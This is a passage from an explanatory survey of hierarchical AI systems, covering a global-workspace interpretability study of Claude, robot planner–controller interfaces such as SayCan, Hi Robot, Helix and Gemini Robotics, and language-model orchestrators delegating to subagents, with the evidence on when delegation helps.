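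This system reached a high success rate in both environments. None of the alternatives learned the tasks within a million attempts, including the earlier hierarchical method CompILE and a version whose metacontroller was trained together with its model. Another version, which had to choose a new code at every step, explored well enough to have a high initial success rate but could not learn from its successes. Keeping the same code for many steps leaves fewer decisions that could have caused a success, so it is easier to identify the ones that did. In these tasks, at least, the hierarchy helped with more than exploration, which had accounted for most of HIRO's advantage.

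Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because they designed the tasks to split neatly into subgoals. The recordings also showed agents already heading for the right kinds of places. Researchers have yet to test whether a language model contains equally convenient orders for, say, the stages of a proof.

### A workspace instead of a chain of command

The metacontroller sends its order to one receiver. In global workspace theory, an influential account of the brain, many specialized processes by contrast work in parallel, mostly without access to one another's results. They compete to put information into a small shared workspace, and whatever gets in becomes available to all of them. A process therefore needs only one code to reach all the others, as with the common format in Hinton's imaginary vision system.

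Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the activation vector *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text. It measures how a small change there would affect the final layer, at that position or any later one *t′*, and averages the result over 1,000 texts:

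*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>]

Combining this with the model's output weights gives one direction for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Moving the activations in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point. The paper uses the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they explain less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

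The model also uses these directions for steps it never writes down. This is more surprising than their effect on what it writes, since they were chosen for their effect on words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer became 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. They took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, so the spider direction wasn't just encoding the answer 8.

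To test whether the J-space had a special role, the researchers located the same intermediate concepts by another method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside had only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space.

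### Who reads the workspace

A broadcast should be useful to more than one part of the network. The researchers replaced the direction for France with the one for China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each time the model answered for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same method worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the change was twice as strong. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The failures were concentrated where the original concept had barely appeared in the lens, so the model may handle those concepts elsewhere, or the lens may represent them badly.

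The clearest evidence that information moves into a common format when a task requires it comes from a test about line length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When a question asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Changing the forties to sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. The model had the length available for both tasks but used the J-space only to answer the question.

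A word's appearance in the lens doesn't mean that any part of the network uses it, so Lowe and colleagues' distinction between signaling and listening applies inside a network too. In passages written in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the model had to name an author who wrote in that language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement.

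Removing the strongest J-space directions gave similar results. The model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but with the heaviest removal its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

All this is good evidence that several kinds of computation use a small common format. It is weaker evidence for a full workspace, which distinct modules would have to share. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines modules as subsystems with strong internal connections and weak connections to each other. Gurnee and colleagues do not show that the processes around the J-space meet this definition.

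The evidence for competition is also incomplete. When Gurnee and colleagues fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled sharply on one country or the other. The researchers say it is unclear whether this apparent competition matches the sudden, competitive entry into the workspace that the theory describes in brains. The lens also covers only concepts with a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss a shared format for anything else.

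The largest difference from the brain is the direction in which information flows. In global workspace theory, the workspace broadcasts back to the processes that supply it. In Claude, information passes from earlier layers to later ones, so an early layer can use a later layer's result only after the model has turned it into text and read it back.

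## Robots: a planner instructing a motor controller

The modules in a robot that clears tables have to run at different speeds. A large model takes a noticeable fraction of a second to interpret a request such as "clear away the trash but leave the dishes", but a hand closing on a paper cup needs corrections much more often than that. Many designers therefore use a slow planner as the manager and a fast controller as the worker. The planner tells trash from dishes and sets subgoals for the controller, which moves the fingers and may never receive the original request.

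The planner is usually a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. The controller is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a vision-language model trained further to output movements. Both learn mostly from recordings of robots at work, whereas HIRO and Director had to learn their subgoals from reward. The designer still has to choose what passes between them, and the two main choices are words and vectors.

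### SayCan: weighing a suggestion by the chance of success

A language model may suggest things that a robot can't do. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a spilled drink, for which a model might recommend a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. The team's system, SayCan, prevents this by limiting the model to 551 predefined skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the can". The model only estimates how likely each description is to be the right next step, rather than writing its own instructions.

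A second estimate comes from the controller's side. For each skill, a value function predicts the reward from the present state. Because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this amounts to the probability that the skill will succeed. The program multiplies the two estimates and carries out the skill with the highest product:

score(*k*) = *p*(*k* | request) × *p*(success | *s*, *k*)

Suppose the robot is across the room from a table with an empty can on it. With invented numbers, the first choice might look like this:

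| Skill | Suits the request | Would succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the can | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Go to the table | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The robot goes to the table. The program adds that step to the text and scores all the skills again. This time, picking up the can has a much better chance of success. The cycle repeats until the language model's best next step is "done".

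The controller receives each description as a vector from a separate, frozen language model. The controller learned what the descriptions meant from demonstrations and practice with rewards. People watched videos of the robot's attempts alongside the instructions it had been given, and an attempt counted as a success if two out of three agreed that the robot had followed the instruction.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 requests and completed 74% of the requests. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. It fell most, from 64% to 18%, for requests where the job was already partly done, because the right step then depended on the robot's situation.

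Giving the controller the whole request never worked, even for requests that needed only one skill. That is weak evidence for a hierarchy, because the controller had learned only short descriptions in a fixed style. SayCan's planner might also have failed on the request about trash and dishes, because it did poorly with negatives such as "a snack that isn't an apple". It got some of these right when it wrote an explanation before scoring the skills.

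### Hi Robot: a new order every second

SayCan's planner can't see the kitchen, but the planner in *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) receives camera images along with the user's request. It writes a short order such as "pick up the cup", and replaces it every second, or immediately if the user says something. The controller receives the order, the images, and the positions of the joints and gripper, but not the user's request. Similarly, a worker in the 1993 maze was not told what orders its manager had received.

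The controller learned what the orders mean from labeled recordings. People operated the robots by remote control, and the team cut the recordings into pieces of one to three seconds with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The controller learned to produce the movements in each piece from its label and images, while the planner learned to produce the label from the images and a request. The team trained the two modules separately, but they share a language because their labels came from the same recordings.

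Those recordings contained few complicated requests, so another vision-language model generated some. Given images of the robot and the label "pick up KitKat", it might write "Can you get me something sweet?" This is similar to hindsight relabeling, in that it keeps the label and adds a request that could have led to it.

Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method and an evaluator who didn't know which method was running. Hi Robot did better than two flat policies, the controller alone and the same controller also trained on the invented requests. The second comparison is the fairer test of the hierarchy. When told to clear only the yellowish things, the flat policy with the extra training often cleared everything, while Hi Robot checked the request again each time it chose an order.

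The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the hierarchy. Hi Robot's planner is a second model with about three billion parameters, so the flat policy had less computation available. The evaluator also had to guess what a flat policy was trying to do when scoring how well it followed instructions.

Two other tests replaced the planner and kept the controller. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model without the robot training, followed instructions far less accurately, and once ordered the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". With a human expert giving the orders, the controller performed almost flawlessly. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from the planner choosing the wrong order. The expert could replace the planner without learning a new code because the orders were in words.

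A single model can do both the planning and the motor control, with words still connecting the two. In *π0.5* (2025), also from the company Physical Intelligence, the model first names a subtask, such as "pick up the cutting board", and then outputs the next short sequence of movements based on it. The paper credits this step, along with data from other robots, the web and human instructors, for the model's ability to work in unfamiliar places.

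### Helix: one vector instead of a sentence

Given the same request about the table, the planner in Figure's *Helix* (2025) would produce a latent vector instead of a written order. The planner is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that converts the request, the image and the robot's posture into this one vector, which it updates 7 to 9 times a second. A controller with 80 million parameters reads the latest vector and outputs movements 200 times a second, or about 25 times per update. The controller has its own view of the scene and can adjust the robot's grip while the vector stays the same.

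The code develops during training, when a program compares the robot's movements with recorded ones and sends the gradient from the controller back through the vector into the planner. Figure accepts the risk that a goal will lose its meaning as an instruction, which FeUdal Networks avoided. In return, the planner learns to include whatever helps the controller reproduce the movement, even if there is no word for it.

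The planner's vector is always slightly out of date by the time the controller uses it. Helix's training therefore includes a matching delay between the two modules' inputs, so the controller learns to work with old instructions.

Figure reports that it trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings and that the system can pick up thousands of household objects it had never encountered. The company gives no success rate for these objects and no comparison with a version whose planner sends words instead of a vector, so Helix shows that a vector can work as an instruction but not that it works better than a sentence.

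### A learned code against language

A direct comparison comes from Shentu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *From LLMs to Actions*. They started with a language model and a controller that already followed written commands, then added one entry to the model's vocabulary to signal an action. When the model produces this entry, the program takes the vector behind it, converts it with a learned matrix and gives it to the controller in place of a command. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three errors:

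*L* = λ<sub>1</sub> *L*<sub>movement</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> *L*<sub>text</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub> *L*<sub>meaning</sub>

The first term is the error in the robot's movements, and the second is the error in the model's written reply. The third keeps the vector close to the one that CLIP, a standard text encoder, produces for the correct written command, and Shentu and colleagues found it necessary. The learned code therefore stays close to language, with some freedom to add to it.

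The first tests used Language Table, a simulated table where a robot arm pushes colored blocks. On its ordinary tasks, which need little planning, the learned code raised the average success rate from 77% to 80%. Shentu and colleagues suggest that the language model's additional capacity may explain part of the gain.

Harder tasks required the robot to work out which block a description referred to, or to sort several blocks into a corner. On these tasks, the team compared the learned code with the controller alone and with three planners that passed written commands: GPT-4V, LLaVA (a smaller vision-language model) without extra training, and the same model trained to write exactly the commands the controller expected.

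The trained LLaVA is the most informative comparison. On the tasks that required identifying a block, it did about as well as giving the controller the correct command directly, and the learned code matched or exceeded that level. On the sorting tasks, the learned code beat all the planners that used words. But the method also trains the controller, while the trained LLaVA used the original one, so some of the advantage may come from a better controller rather than from the code.

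The last test was CALVIN, a simulated desk with drawers and other objects, where the robot has to complete five instructions in a row. GPT-4 had reworded the instructions, and the robot had not seen this version of the desk before. The table gives the share of trials that got at least that far:

| Instructions completed | RoboFlamingo | 3D Diffuser Actor | Learned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
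| 2 | 33.0% | 39.1% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 20.3% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 11.7% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Average number | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.78 |

The average is the sum of the five rates. (The paper prints 0.40 for RoboFlamingo, which doesn't fit its own figures.)

RoboFlamingo is a vision-language model that outputs movements itself, and 3D Diffuser Actor is the learned-code system's controller, given the instructions directly. Neither has a planner that passes words to a controller. A language model that rewrote each unfamiliar instruction in familiar terms might have closed much of the gap, so the CALVIN results are clearer evidence for using a language model than for having it pass a vector.

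Together, the results suggest that in simulation a learned code can do at least as well as words. They don't show how much of the gain comes from the code.

### What each interface gives up

When a planner gives its instructions in words, a person can read "pick up the bowl", see that the bowl isn't trash and stop the robot. In Hi Robot, the user can say "that's not trash", and the planner changes its instruction. Words also let a designer replace one module and keep the other. Ahn and colleagues replaced SayCan's language model with a weaker one without retraining the controller, and the robot still carried out 61% of requests, down from 74%.

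Verbal instructions leave out much of a movement. Shentu and colleagues give the example of instructing a robot to dance. Similarly, "pick up the plate" doesn't specify where to hold it, how hard to grip or when to start lifting. The controller can often work out these details from its cameras, but these omissions matter when the planner has relevant information that the controller lacks. For example, if the user has mentioned that a plate is cracked, the planner could add "gently", but this would help only if the controller's training had connected that word with a lighter grip.

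A vector can specify a grip or a speed that language has no word for, but it makes the modules depend on each other. Figure says that separating Helix's modules lets its engineers improve each one independently. They can change each module's internal design this way, but a new planner would still have to learn to produce vectors that the old controller could use. In Hi Robot, an expert took over the planner's job, which a person could not do if the planner had to produce vectors.

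The system from Shentu and colleagues stays partly readable by producing a sentence, such as "I will move the blue cube", along with each vector. The controller receives only the vector, so if the sentence and the vector disagreed, someone reading the sentence would misunderstand what the controller had been told to do.

*Fast-in-Slow* (2025) ties the modules together even more closely by putting the fast module inside the slow one. It argues that a separate controller can't make full use of what the vision-language model has learned.

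### Gemini Robotics and the systems of 2026

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, the planner instructs the action model in ordinary language. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, can look up information online before it writes instructions. Briefly's *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI* describes how the system would sort laundry. The planner would write the steps, and the action model would work out how to approach each one before moving. The action model therefore does some of the planning itself, handling details that the planner can leave out.

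The planner can also call a different VLA, or any function that a developer supplies, as Byrne and Xia (2025) explain in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*. The planner's successor directs a humanoid and can also steer a four-legged Spot robot to fetch a snack, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

That successor is part of Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The planner coordinates tasks that last several minutes, and the action model controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingers. The action model takes images and language as input, so the planner can still send it instructions as sentences. Google kept this division between planner and action model in Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*)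 also calls a vision-language-action model.

Version 2.5 came out in November 2026. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that humanoids using it assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a success rate of 96%. The model runs on remote servers, which delays its responses. The success rate is Google's own figure for repetitive work, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would handle an unfamiliar table.

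Figure has kept the two modules of Helix and added a third below them. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026), the middle module sends target joint positions 200 times a second, and the lowest module handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The two interfaces therefore use different codes. A joint angle means the same thing to any module that controls that joint, so the lower interface is closer to HIRO's goals than to a latent vector.

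The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a demonstration in which Figure's robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. We can't tell from one successful run how often the robot fails. Google and Figure also use different robots and tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether words or vectors make the better interface.

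### How the planner learns of a failure

Suppose the planner instructs the controller to pick up a cup that is stuck to the table. SayCan's value function may predict that the attempt will fail. If it doesn't, the language model gets no report of the failure. The program adds "pick up the cup" to the list of completed steps whether or not the robot succeeded, so the next step may be to carry a cup the robot isn't holding. Ahn and colleagues point to a follow-up system, Inner Monologue, which addresses this by adding feedback from success detectors, scene descriptions or people to the language model's prompt.

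A planner with a camera is more likely to detect that a subtask has failed. Hi Robot's planner gets new images each second, so it can detect that the cup is still there. Shentu and colleagues trained their planner to recognize from the image whether a subtask was under way or finished, but none of their training stages covered a failed subtask. Helix's controller estimates what percentage of the task is complete, which helps the system move from one behavior to the next. An estimate that stayed at 40% might indicate a problem but would not identify it.

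The planner in Gemini Robotics 2 uses video to track progress and can retry failed steps. Parada also describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a new benchmark that tests whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help when it is unsure.

Such predictions require detailed knowledge of the controller. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the system succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, though the two instructions look equally reasonable. SayCan's value functions could express that difference for each skill on its list, but a planner that writes free text has to learn it some other way.

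Shi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in Hi Robot, where each module's only information about the other's abilities comes from training examples. They suggest telling the planner how well the controller completes each order. The controller already receives the gripper's position, which could help show whether the fingers closed on the cup or on empty air. The planner receives only the images, so if they show the cup still on the table, it may order the same failed grasp again.

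## Language models that delegate to subagents

A robot's planner can command only the movements that its controller has learned to connect with a word or a vector. When both modules are language models, the manager can write its instructions in English, which the worker can already interpret. Nobody has to invent a code, and the goal space includes almost anything a person could put into words.

Engineers usually call the manager in such a system an orchestrator. It is a language model that splits up a task and gives each part to a subagent, which is another model instance. The two may be copies of the same model, with the same training, but their context windows differ. A context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. The orchestrator's window may hold a long conversation with the user, earlier search results and its own reasoning about how to divide the work. A subagent's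 window starts with little more than its instructions. The subagent can interpret the words, but may be unable to tell which of several possible jobs the instructions describe.

### How Anthropic's research system divides a question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature of its Claude models, which answers questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, works as follows:

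1. It thinks through the question and saves a plan outside its context window. The window holds 200,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and the program cuts off anything beyond that.
2. It writes a task for each subagent and starts several at once, typically three to five.
3. Each subagent searches, judges what it has found, adjusts its next search and finally reports back.
4. The lead agent combines the reports. If something is missing, it starts more subagents.
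5. A separate agent goes through the finished text and matches each claim to a source.

In one test, the task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. A single agent searched for them one after another and failed. A system in which a lead agent split the job among subagents found the correct answers. Each subagent can read many pages and return only a short result, so the pages don't fill up the lead agent's context window.

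### A vague brief and a full one

Early versions of the lead agent wrote orders such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. All three had done what the order asked. Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, clear boundaries, guidance on tools and sources, and a format for the answer. The full brief in this table is an invented example with those four parts:

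| Part | Vague brief | Full brief |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Research the semiconductor shortage | Find out which carmakers cut production in 2021 for lack of chips, and by how many vehicles |
| Boundaries | None | Leave out 2025, which another subagent is covering, and stop after 15 searches |
| Sources | None | Start with company filings and use news reports only to fill gaps |
| Form of the answer | None | A table with one row per company and a link for every number |

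A subagent might guess a sensible format or find good sources by itself, but it can't guess the boundaries of its task, because they depend on what the orchestrator has told the other subagents, and it can't see those instructions.

The limit on searches matters because the models were poor at judging how much effort a question needed. Some early lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple query, and some agents kept looking for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic therefore added rules to the prompt. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten subagents.

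Human testers noticed that the agents chose web pages designed to rank well in search engines over academic papers that ranked lower. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped correct this.

Even in English, some words have to get their meaning from experience. A subagent chooses a tool by reading its description, and a bad description can mislead it. Anthropic had an agent try out a badly described tool dozens of times and then rewrite the description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. The new description was better grounded because it matched what happened when an agent used the tool.

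### What comes back, and what it costs

The subagents' reports have the same weakness as the orders, because a summary leaves out whatever the subagent treated as unimportant. If the lead agent then summarizes that summary, more detail disappears. Anthropic recommends letting subagents save long results, such as code or data, as files and send the lead agent only references to them.

In the 2025 system, the lead agent waited for a group of subagents to finish before it continued. It could not correct a subagent that had misunderstood its task, and one slow search held up everything else. Hi Robot's planner, by contrast, could replace a bad command after one second.

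Anthropic tested a system in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, or say whether the single agent was allowed to use as many tokens.

Anthropic reports that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and that a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". The 90.2% improvement is therefore good evidence that delegation lets a system use more tokens productively, but weak evidence that dividing the work is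 better than giving the same tokens to one agent.

Anthropic also advises against this design for jobs where the agents all need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It says such jobs include most coding.

### Decisions that nobody wrote down

One day before Anthropic's account appeared, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build such systems. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines a request for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent has to build the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. The orchestrator then has to combine them.

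Sending each subagent the original request would prevent only some of these mistakes, because the subagent would still lack any earlier conversation and any files the orchestrator read before dividing the work. Yan's first principle is therefore to share the complete record of what the agents have done.

That still isn't enough if two subagents work at the same time, because neither can see the other's choices. The bird and the background may both fit their briefs and still have different visual styles. This leads to Yan's second principle, that "actions carry implicit decisions". A fuller brief could settle the style in advance, but the orchestrator would have to foresee every such choice before the subagents start.

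Yan gives another example from 2024, when many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model sometimes made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, a single model more often did both jobs.

Yan's alternative was one agent with one continuous context. For very long tasks, he would add a second model that condenses the history into its main events and decisions. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, points out that this makes two agents. This is a good objection because deciding which details the main agent will need is much the same problem as writing a brief. Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* compares Yan's position to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. But processor cores run programs that spell out every step, so the comparison doesn't show how agents would handle decisions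 that nobody has stated.

The two companies disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Anthropic had built a system whose subagents only read, so they couldn't damage each other's work, while Yan was thinking mainly of systems that write code. He noted with approval that Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, used a subagent mostly to answer questions, and never in parallel with the main agent.

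### One writer and several advisers

Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) partly changed his position. Cognition had found that several agents can usefully contribute to a task as long as only one of them makes the changes. Yan still thought that swarms of agents writing in parallel had little practical use.

One of Cognition's designs reverses the usual hierarchy by having a small, cheap model do the work and letting it consult a larger one when it gets stuck. The smaller model therefore has to recognize when it is stuck and know what to ask. Cognition addresses this by sending the larger model a full copy of the smaller one's context with a broad question, such as what to do next. The larger model may still lack information, such as the contents of a file that the smaller one never opened. It tends to guess by default, so Cognition has it tell the smaller model to read the file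 and ask again.

The arrangement did not work well with SWE-1.5, Cognition's own fast model, which was bad at judging when to ask. It worked better between leading models of similar strength, which could each take the parts they were best at. Yan gives no measurements for this comparison.

Cognition also lets one Devin manage others on larger jobs. The managing Devins gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little information on, and wrote as if the subagents had all the same information they did. The subagents did not report discoveries that would have changed what the others were doing. Yan attributes this lack of reporting to training, which had never required such messages.

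Because of the first habit, Anthropic's advice to write detailed briefs needs a qualification. Detail about the result and the boundaries helps because only the orchestrator has that information, but detail about the method helps only if the orchestrator knows the situation better than the subagent does. The managers in Dayan and Hinton's 1993 system avoided this problem by giving commands such as South, which left the choice of route to the worker.

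### What goes wrong in recorded runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. They distinguish 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
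| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking the output inadequately |

The percentages are shares of the failures the study found, so they don't give the chance that a run will fail. The categories seem reliable. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports that the team developed them from 150 of the traces with the help of human experts, whose agreement reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

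The second category shows that agents can share a language and still misunderstand each other. A language model can produce a plausible response to almost any sentence, so a misunderstood order may look exactly like an understood one. A dog that has never heard a certain whistle may just stand there, which the shepherd will notice. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found similar failures when agents solved puzzles together. In one group of 109 descriptions of failed runs, an agent had moved without confirming the layout. In another group of 64, an agent had stated a wrong count without confirming it.

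Credit assignment is also hard after a run has finished. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error message. When several language models judged the same failed runs, they sometimes disagreed about the cause. When users complained that Anthropic's agents missed obvious information, its engineers couldn't tell whether the searches, the sources or the tools caused the problem until they began recording full traces.

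### Which tasks gain from delegation

Isolating the effect of delegation requires giving a single agent the same resources as a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, prompts and total token budget.

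The table compares a single agent with two kinds of team. In one, an orchestrator directs subagents. In the other, agents work independently and a program joins their answers. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | With an orchestrator | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
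| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among subagents because one can study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other. Crafting in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. An orchestrator assigned one subagent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for reasoning.

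The web research result is the most surprising when compared with Anthropic's 90.2% gain. The two tests used different questions, and the agents in this study had only about 4,800 tokens per trial, which is very few for research. Still, the gain almost disappeared when both sides had equal budgets, which fits Anthropic's explanation that most of its gain came from the extra tokens. Agents that debated as peers, without an orchestrator, gained 9.2% on the same task.

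Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This finding held up best under the study's statistical checks. If it holds for newer models, then as single agents improve, delegation will stop helping on some of the tasks where it helped in 2025. The results for fixing software and for command-line tasks are less certain because each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

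Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web research task. With all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. This casts doubt on Anthropic's choice to give the lead role to its stronger model, though only for one kind of task. In Hi Robot, by contrast, most of the remaining failures came from the planner.

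Adding more agents soon brings diminishing returns. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed token budget, each agent has too few tokens to reason well once there are more than three or four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in teams building web applications, tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while the team's total kept rising as agents were added.

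### How errors spread and what checking changes

Small losses of meaning add up along a chain of agents. Suppose each handoff has a 0.95 probability of preserving the meaning of the task, independently of the others. The probability that the meaning survives five handoffs is then 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.77. The same calculation applies to five subagents working in parallel if the final answer needs all five parts.

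Now suppose that someone checks every handoff, catches four out of five misunderstandings, raises no false alarms and has the handoff repeated once. Each handoff then succeeds with a probability of

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and all five with a probability of about 0.94. A single check of the same quality at the end, followed by a complete rerun, gives about 0.91. It needs only one check instead of five, but it doesn't show which handoff went wrong.

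Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Subagents that run the same model may misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, and so may a checker that runs that model.

Kim and colleagues found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under an orchestrator in their experiments. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. For failed tasks, they put the factor at only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of their tasks, systems with an orchestrator failed 53.7%, and independent agents failed 63.0%.

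The study attributes the better results of teams with an orchestrator to the orchestrator reading the subagents' work before combining it. Independent agents overlooked facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 8.3% for agents with an orchestrator. Letting the subagents also talk to each other did not help, and the rate of misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from 1.8% to 12.4%. But the evidence that checking caused the better results is limited, because the error factor did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams.

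An agent that checks another's work needs some independence from it. Cognition has one agent review code that another has written, and Yan reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe. Both agents can run the same model. The review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the coder's context and has to work out what the code does from the code alone. Starting without that context also avoids the decline in quality that models show when their context grows very long. But the reviewer may object to something the user asked for, so the coding agent, which knows the user's instructions, decides which objections to act on. Yan doesn't say how many of the objections are false alarms.

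Having more agents look at a result does not mean that it gets checked. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability estimate even though the later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticized each other's answers until the correct minority view disappeared.

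Checking is easiest when a program can do it. Yan observes that the best-known demonstrations of large agent teams, including a web browser of 200,000 lines of code and a C compiler of 100,000, all had a simple test of success. Most software has no such test, because its quality depends partly on what people want from it.

### Training the orchestrator

Anthropic taught its lead agent to delegate mainly by rewriting the prompt. The alternative is to let the lead agent learn from reward, which brings back the difficulties of earlier hierarchies. Suppose three subagents work on a question. Two do well, the third returns nonsense, and the lead agent ignores the nonsense and gives the right answer. If training rewards every agent for that answer, the third subagent learns to return more nonsense. Had the answer been wrong, training would have penalized the two that did well. The lead agent's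 problem is also non-stationary, because the subagents change as they learn.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, deals with both problems by freezing the subagents. The orchestrator has tools for creating subagents and giving them tasks. Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents' actions out of the calculation. A subagent's report is therefore like a page of search results to the orchestrator, because both come from an environment that behaves the same way throughout training.

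This makes credit assignment easier because only the orchestrator's decisions are left to judge, namely how it split the question, what it wrote in each brief and which reports it believed. In the example, it would learn from the reward that ignoring the third report was right. It still has to work out which of its decisions mattered.

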